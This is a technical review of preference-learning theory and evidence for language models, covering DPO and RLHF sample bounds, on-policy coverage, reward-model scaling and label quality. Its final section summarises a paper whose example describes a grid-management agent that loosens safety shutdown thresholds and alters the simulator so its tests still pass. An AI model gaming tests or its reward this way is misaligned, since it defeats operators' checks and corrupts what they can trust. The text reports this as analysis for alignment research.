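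Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds, with a reward model as the labeller. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for their length, SE-POPO won 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 38.2 per cent for XPO, an earlier exploration method, and 36.1 per cent for iterative DPO. When the reward model used in training was also the judge, SE-POPO's lead over DPO was only about one percentage point.

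Another test varied the source of the second answer. After three rounds, iterative DPO had a win rate of 91.2 per cent over the starting model when both answers came from the current policy, and 89.4 per cent when one came from the starting model. The difference is small but in the direction the theory predicts.

### Fitting a reward model or fitting the policy directly

RLHF and DPO can learn from the same comparisons, and which of them needs fewer depends on whether rewards or policies are simpler to describe. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study rewards that are weighted sums of d_R features, and policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of d_P features plus a constant for each prompt. With exact optimisation, their bounds on the shortfall are of the order of

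√(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO,

leaving out coverage, logarithms and the reward given up because of the penalty itself.

RLHF can use a very small β to reduce the shortfall caused by the penalty. DPO can't, because its bound has β in the denominator and grows as β shrinks. The best compromise for DPO is a β of the order of √(d_P/n), which gives a shortfall of about the same size. By these bounds, DPO needs ten times as many comparisons as RLHF if the policy has 1,000 features and the reward has 100.

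For a fixed β, DPO's bound falls as 1/n and RLHF's only as 1/√n. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO seems to do better with large samples when d_R and d_P are equal. This advantage is doubtful, because the proof by Swamy and colleagues implies that exact training gives the same policy with either method, and so the same error, if both use the same features and the same β. RLHF's slower bound draws on the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, which doesn't use the fact that the penalised objective is flat near its peak.

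The difference in complexity is more convincing. For single answers, the two dimensions may be similar, but in multi-step tasks a simple goal can require a complicated policy, as in the earlier maze example. The later analysis by Swamy and colleagues supports this, since the online method lost its advantage when judging a summary became as hard as writing one.

DPO may do better than RLHF when no weighted sum of features fits the true reward exactly. If the best fit is wrong by up to e, the bound for RLHF includes an extra 2e that more comparisons can't remove. For DPO, Nika and colleagues show that the extra term shrinks as β does, provided that the divergence between the best policy of the assumed form and the best penalised policy stays bounded. This condition can fail when the assumed form leads to a policy that favours the wrong answer, because the divergence then grows in proportion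 to 1/β and the extra term doesn't disappear.

### How coverage improves during training

Coverage can improve without special exploration if the compared outputs come from the latest policy. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse a form of DPO that generates pairs from the current policy, collects labels and fits the next policy to them. Every round penalises divergence from the original reference policy.

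For example, suppose a prompt has two outputs, and the reference policy produces the second only 1 per cent of the time. The second output's reward is 0.46 higher, so with β = 0.1 the best penalised policy would produce both equally often. Only 2 per cent of pairs from the reference policy contain two different outputs, and the rest carry no information. The first 10,000 pairs therefore contain about 200 useful comparisons, which give an estimate of the reward gap with a standard error of about 0.15.

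Dividing this by β gives an error of about 1.5 in the policy's log-odds, so the new policy will typically produce the second output between 19 and 81 per cent of the time. Within that range, at least 31 per cent of the next 10,000 pairs contain different outputs. Fitting the policy to those pairs typically brings the second output's probability to between 41 and 59 per cent. It would take about 155,000 pairs, instead of 20,000, to reach the same accuracy using only pairs from the reference policy.

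Kim and colleagues measure coverage by a number C. For each direction, they take how much the features vary under the target policy and divide it by how much they vary under the policy that generates the pairs. C is the largest of these ratios, and is about 25 in the example. Their general results use the largest value of C among policies whose weights are within a distance R of the target's. The table gives the number of comparisons needed for an error of ε in the weights, ignoring constants and most logarithms.

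| Source of the pairs | Comparisons needed | With R = 10, C = e¹⁰ and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy only | at least C/ε² | 2.2 million |
| Latest policy, in log(R/ε) rounds | at most log(R/ε) × the larger of C and R²/ε² | about 100,000 |

The lower bound applies to every method that learns only from the reference policy's outputs, though it describes a worst case in which the reference policy is heavily skewed and the target is nearly uniform. The upper bound assumes β is about 1/R, which keeps the rewards in a limited range.

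Even when the developer uses the latest policy, poor initial coverage means each batch must be at least of order C, or the next policy may be no better. In the two-output example, a first batch of 100 pairs would contain only about two useful comparisons. But the number of comparisons needed no longer scales with C multiplied by 1/ε². If coverage improves quickly enough as the policy approaches the target, the batches after the first can also be smaller, except for one large batch at the end for precision.

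Kim and colleagues also give a design that removes C. Half the pairs come from the current policy and half from a distribution over prompts and outputs that the developer computes in advance to keep the largest prediction error small. With d features, two rounds of about dR²/ε² comparisons each are enough. But computing the distribution involves all possible outputs for every prompt, which is impractical for free text.

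In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, five rounds of on-policy DPO steadily improved a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, while five passes over the first round's pairs soon stopped helping and then made the model worse. But the on-policy method received five times as many labels, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better coverage from that of more data. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a tenfold reduction in the labels needed, which is stronger evidence about the effect of coverage, although their method also differed in other ways.

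A second experiment tested the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model on AlpacaEval 2.0. Its length-corrected win rate rose from 32.0 per cent to 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 per cent after one, two and three on-policy rounds. Three passes of DPO over fixed data reached 41.3 per cent, which the on-policy method did not pass until its second round. Reward models supplied the labels in both experiments.

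Kim and colleagues also examined how much is lost because each label is a noisy choice. If a reward model supplies the exact reward difference for each pair, the error falls as 1/n rather than 1/√n until it reaches the reward model's error. The faster rate made little difference in the chat experiment, where a version trained on the reward model's predicted choice probabilities reached 44.0 per cent after three rounds, slightly below the 45.4 per cent for on-policy DPO.

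## Where does the theory say little about actual training?

The theory gives little idea of how accurate a particular reward model will be. With realistic numbers, a standard error bound is larger than the largest error the model could make. The bounds also leave out what a language model learned before it was trained on comparisons, how labels depend on one another, and how carefully people chose them. Measurements from 2025 suggest that these omissions matter a great deal. In one study, adding 12 million pairs with unchecked labels brought no improvement, while a few hundred thousand checked pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model.

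### A guaranteed error of 30 on a range of 5

For a reward based on d features, the earlier bound by Zhu and colleagues puts the typical error in the reward gap at no more than about

C × √(d/n) × (2 + e^R + e^(−R)),

where n is the number of comparisons and R is the reward range. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B, two mid-sized language models. With 100,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 0.2. For a range of 5, the factor in brackets is about 150, so the guaranteed error is about 30C. Zhu and colleagues don't specify C, but the steps of their proof put it at about 1 or 2 for this many features.

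The lemma as printed has R/2 in the exponents, which would reduce the error to 2.9. Its proof uses R, which is correct because two rewards between −2.5 and 2.5 can differ by 5.

An error of 30 is six times the reward range. If the true and fitted gaps both lie between −5 and 5, they can't differ by more than 10, so the bound would hold even if the labels were random. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5 takes 3.7 million comparisons, but a developer could get the same guarantee without data by guessing that every gap is zero. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.2 takes 2.3 billion comparisons.

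The bound is correct, but it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. The proof uses the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of 5, which is only 1/150, for every pair. It also allows every label to be as noisy as a label on a tie. But when the gap is 5, the better output nearly always wins, so the label varies very little. The large-sample formula from earlier sections uses the slope and the noise at the same gap.

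| Calculation for 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons | Typical error in the gap |
|---|---|
| Guarantee, with C = 1 | 30 |
| Large-sample formula, every gap equal to 5 | 2.5 |
| Large-sample formula, rewards nearly equal | 0.4 |
| Lower bound, with the constants of the earlier proof | 0.001 |

The 2.5 figure is rough, since the worse output would win only about 670 of the comparisons, too few to fit 4,096 weights reliably. The range from 0.001 to 30 is too wide for planning a dataset. The prediction that quadrupling the comparisons halves the error is more useful, and researchers can check it against measurements.

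### What the model already knows

The bound treats all the weights as unknown at the start, so the number of comparisons needed always grows with the number of features. By that reasoning, GPT-3, with 12,288 features, would need 16 times as many comparisons as the smallest GPT-2, with 768. In practice, larger models usually learn more from the same comparisons.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained seven reward models on the same 26 million pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Among those built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 70.9 for the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 79.3 for the largest, with 8 billion. A reward model built on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 85.8. Both 8-billion-parameter models have 4,096 numbers in the last hidden layer, so they had the same d, as well as the same n and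 loss function. The 6.5-point difference between them must come largely from the models' design and earlier training, which the bound leaves out.

Earlier training could reduce the number of comparisons needed. If it left only 1,000 plausible reward functions, picking one would take about 10 bits, or at least 28 labels at the 0.36 bits per label estimated for InstructGPT. In the earlier example, estimating 4,096 unknown weights took about 410,000 comparisons. Nobody knows how many reward functions a pretrained model leaves plausible, so this calculation can't replace the bound, but it shows why d may be a poor measure of what remains to be learned.

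In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found signs of such knowledge when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on votes from online forums. They trained one version on 800,000 pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and another only on pairs from its mathematics board. The two versions predicted people's votes in Chatbot Arena with accuracies of 62.8 and 62.9 per cent. If the features were unconnected, comparisons of mathematical answers would carry no information about qualities that vary only in other kinds of answer.

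The same team trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 15 million StackExchange pairs and then fine-tuned it on three smaller preference datasets. The table compares this model with one that was fine-tuned on the same datasets but not trained on the StackExchange pairs.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Pairs | Mathematics: without, with | Code: without, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 69.9%, 77.2% | 60.8%, 69.3% |
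| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 72.8%, 78.2% | 67.3%, 70.2% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 79.4%, 83.0% | 72.2%, 73.5% |

The forum training helped most when there was little other data. In mathematics, 7,000 pairs with forum training gave better results than 100,000 pairs without it, although the datasets also differ in quality. The extra knowledge came from other people's comparisons, so the gain measures the value of a related dataset rather than of ordinary text.

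### One judgement per pair

Ranking theory assumes that the same outputs appear in many comparisons. A language-model dataset may instead contain 100,000 prompts with two answers each and one judgement per pair, which gives 200,000 unknown rewards but only 100,000 comparisons. Fitting each pair separately under Bradley-Terry would make every estimated gap in reward infinite, because the chosen answer won its only comparison.

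A reward model avoids this by giving similar answers similar rewards. Developers also stop training early, and WorldPM used each forum pair only once. But the bounds describe the weights that minimise the loss, and training that stops early doesn't reach them. A network large enough to fit every label could keep widening the gaps between rewards without ever reaching a minimum. A real reward model's accuracy depends on how it generalises from one pair to another, which a bound with fixed features has to assume in advance.

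The proof by Zhu and colleagues also needs labels with independent errors, so that the errors partly cancel when added up. Errors by the same annotator may not cancel. Survey statisticians use a standard correction for this:

effective number of labels = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's errors. Suppose 50 people each provide 2,000 labels and the developer wants to know how much people in general care about length. With a correlation of only 0.01, the 100,000 labels are worth about 4,800 independent ones. However many more labels the same 50 people provided, the total could never be worth more than 5,000. Recruiting more people would help.

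Shared prompts cause a similar problem. If every labeller misreads an ambiguous question in the same way, repeating it adds little information. Zhu and colleagues count a whole ranking as one observation. This accounts for the dependence between pairs from the same ranking, but not for the dependence between rankings that share an annotator or prompt.

### How accuracy grows with data

Researchers trained preference models on forum votes before 2025, but on a smaller scale. Wang and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Amanda Askell and colleagues found that this training reduced the number of human comparisons needed afterwards. Askell's team had only 5,000 human comparisons and tested on data of the same kind.

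The WorldPM experiments cover a much wider range. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million forum pairs and measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 other test sets as the training data grew.

| What the test pairs required | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and well-written but irrelevant answers | Loss fell as a power law at all three model sizes |
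| Recognising correct answers in code, mathematics and other subjects | Loss fell consistently for the 72-billion model, in only some subjects for the 7-billion model and in none for the smallest |
| Predicting preferences of people or GPT-4 | Loss soon levelled off or rose |

Under a power law, each doubling of the data multiplies the loss by the same factor. Theory for fixed features predicts more specifically that the loss should exceed its lowest possible value by about d/(2n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. The largest model has 8,192 features, so this excess would be about 0.004 after a million comparisons, and the next 14 million could reduce the loss by no more than that.

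The training loss is the fairest test of this prediction because each pair appeared only once, so the loss was always measured on pairs the model hadn't seen, from the same source as its training data. Wang and colleagues report that this loss fell by about the same amount each time the number of training pairs doubled. A curve of the form d/(2n) would flatten much sooner. The largest model's loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which doesn't fit any smooth rate.

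The model updated its weights once per 10,000 pairs, so 15 million pairs gave only about 1,500 updates, and the sudden drop came after about 1,260. The curve therefore mixes the effect of more information with the effect of longer training, and it doesn't prove that the model needed so many comparisons. Testing the two effects separately would require several passes over smaller datasets.

A power law does not confirm Luo and colleagues' theory for neural networks either. Their formula depends on smoothness and the number of inputs, which nobody has measured for language, so almost any slope would fit the theory.

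Average accuracy can also combine two different learning curves. On forum pairs where people preferred the longer answer, the model was right 82 per cent of the time very early in training and stayed near that level. Where they preferred the shorter one, it began at 57 per cent and improved slowly. Much of the later data went into learning the exceptions to a simple rule that people prefer longer answers.

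Disagreement between labellers might explain why the loss on preference tests levelled off, since no model can predict an evenly split vote, but it can't explain why the loss sometimes rose. The rise suggests that what the model learned from StackExchange votes conflicted with what the test's judges wanted. Wang and colleagues found that the model relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while some judges still favoured long answers. Correcting for style made the largest model's advantage clearer, but more data still brought no benefit on the preference tests.

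### More labels or better ones?

Using an early version of the Skywork dataset, Liu and colleagues compared adding unchecked pairs with adding pairs whose labels had passed a check. The unchecked pairs brought almost no gain, and after 12 million of them the reward model was no better than the one trained on the small starting set. The score kept rising with checked pairs. After training on about 290,000 pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters had passed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

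Random errors alone are unlikely to explain this. A label that is right 60 per cent of the time carries about 0.03 bits, so 12 million of them would carry about 350,000 bits, while the 290,000 checked labels carry at most 290,000 bits, one each. The unchecked labels must have been close to random, shared the same errors or concerned qualities that the benchmarks didn't test.

The team also swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some of the discarded pairs and added these pairs to the 26 million checked ones. The average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Labels that are wrong three times in four carry as much information as labels that are right three times in four, if the developer knows to reverse them.

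The two datasets differed in more than checking. The team also looked for pairs similar to those the current model got wrong, so some of the gain may come from choosing informative pairs. A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence about the labelling itself, because the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help.

| Help for the annotators | Average benchmark score |
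|---|---|
| No additional labels | 71.0 |
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 |
| Notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Notes, search engines, other AI models and code execution | 74.2 |

Models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance. The 3.2-point gain is much more convincing. Someone comparing the answers about the South African president could settle the question with a quick search, while ten people who don't know the answer might all prefer whichever response sounds more confident.

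Most bounds treat checked and unchecked labels as equivalent, because they count only the number of comparisons. The earlier information formula allows a rough correction. If checking raises accuracy from 75 to 90 per cent, the information per label rises from 0.19 to 0.53 bits, so checking is worthwhile if a checked label takes less than 2.8 times as long as an unchecked one. When unchecked errors all point the same way, checking is worth more than this estimate, because extra unchecked labels can't correct those errors.

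Filtering labels with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human filtering. The language models did 0.9 points better when shown similar examples that people had already labelled.

### Does a better reward model give a better policy?

A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark doesn't reliably produce a better policy. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that found only a weak relationship, and sometimes a negative one, between scores on RewardBench, a widely used test, and later results. Benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. The Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters scored lower on RewardBench than a 70-billion-parameter rival (90.3 against 95.1), but averaged higher over all seven benchmarks (75.2 against 73.8).

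A reward model that ranks most pairs correctly can still mislead training if it overrates a few answers, as the previous section explained. Suppose a model ranks ordinary answers perfectly, but one answer in 100 is bad and contains a trick that earns it the top score. Only 2 per cent of random pairs contain one such answer and one ordinary answer, so the model still ranks about 98 per cent of pairs correctly. But a developer who generates 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward will get a bad answer 47 per cent of the time. With 256 answers, this rises to 92 per cent.

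Wang and colleagues used this kind of selection to test their reward models trained on forum data, choosing the best of 256 answers from a smaller language model. On AlpacaEval, the 72-billion-parameter reward model did best after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena-Hard, another test with an AI judge, performance improved until about 10 million pairs, roughly 17 times as many. The reward model had come to favour shorter answers, which Arena-Hard's instructions to the judge explicitly call for, while AlpacaEval tends to score longer answers higher. The amount of data a reward model seems to need therefore depends on the test used.

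The team also ran reinforcement learning with each of two reward models, one of which had first been trained on forum votes. The policy trained with that model scored higher on every test, including coding (64.5 versus 56.6) and Arena-Hard (93.1 versus 91.1), though the difference on AlpacaEval was tiny (91.0 versus 90.9). This shows that a better reward model can improve a policy, but two reward models are too few to show how closely reward model accuracy and policy quality are related.

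### How many bits does a safe objective need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy are much more pessimistic about agents that act in the world. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), they argue that specifying a safe objective for a sufficiently capable agent would take an impractical amount of information. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. In one example, an agent manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. It reduces outages by loosening the thresholds for protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

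In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only some outcomes are attainable. The designer must fix the objective without knowing which ones. The agent then learns what is attainable and picks the attainable outcome with the highest score. If each outcome has a chance a of being attainable, the proof divides the outcomes at random into 1/a groups, only one of which is attainable. The objective has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group, since any group could be the attainable one. The number of bits it must contain about the designer's true preferences is therefore at least

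(1/a) × D,

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the required chance of a safe result and the chance that a random outcome is safe.

Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the designer wants a safe result 90 per cent of the time. D is then 8.5 bits. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective needs at least 8.5 million bits. At 0.36 bits per label, that is about 24 million comparisons, slightly fewer than the checked pairs in the Skywork dataset. If the chance is one in a billion, the number rises to about 24 billion.

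Marklund and colleagues suggest that the numbers in practice could be much larger. For a coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a plan that covers every contingency might include millions or billions of outcomes. But D measures the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, this takes about ten bits, however long the record is. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare, as would happen if nearly every possible record were meaningless.

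The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that learning the reward of one gives no information about the others. The forum results are evidence against this for ordinary answers, because training on mathematics improved predictions about other subjects. A second theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a reward, but still treats different groups as independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may help little, because similar outcomes may be attainable only in the same circumstances. How much it helps depends on how broad the groups are. If the designer could treat "the grid works and its operators remain in control" as one group, and that group were attainable half the time, the bound in the example would fall from 8.5 million bits to 17.

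Pretraining weakens the conclusion further. The theorem applies to all the information the objective contains about the designer's preferences, whatever its source, so it doesn't require many comparisons if other data supply most of the bits. At 3 bits per token, a trillion tokens of text contain 3 trillion bits, and the 8.5 million bits in the example are less than three millionths of that. Most text has nothing to do with preferences, but a small fraction could be enough, and comparisons might then only need to select among preferences the model has already learned to represent.

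Those preferences may not extend to the outcomes that a very capable agent might seek, because text mostly describes situations that people have experienced or imagined. A model can predict which answers about cooking or mathematics people prefer and still give a high reward to an outcome that nobody has considered. Marklund and colleagues' argument is most convincing for such unfamiliar outcomes, where it is less unreasonable to assume that rewards are independent.

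Two further assumptions limit how well the theory applies to current training. The first is that the agent maximises the objective without restraint, whereas RLHF penalises departures from the reference policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information can improve on an untrained policy if such a penalty is strong enough. The second is that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns which outcomes are attainable. If the agent could ask for feedback after learning this, only one group of outcomes would matter, and the minimum in the example would be 8.5 bits.
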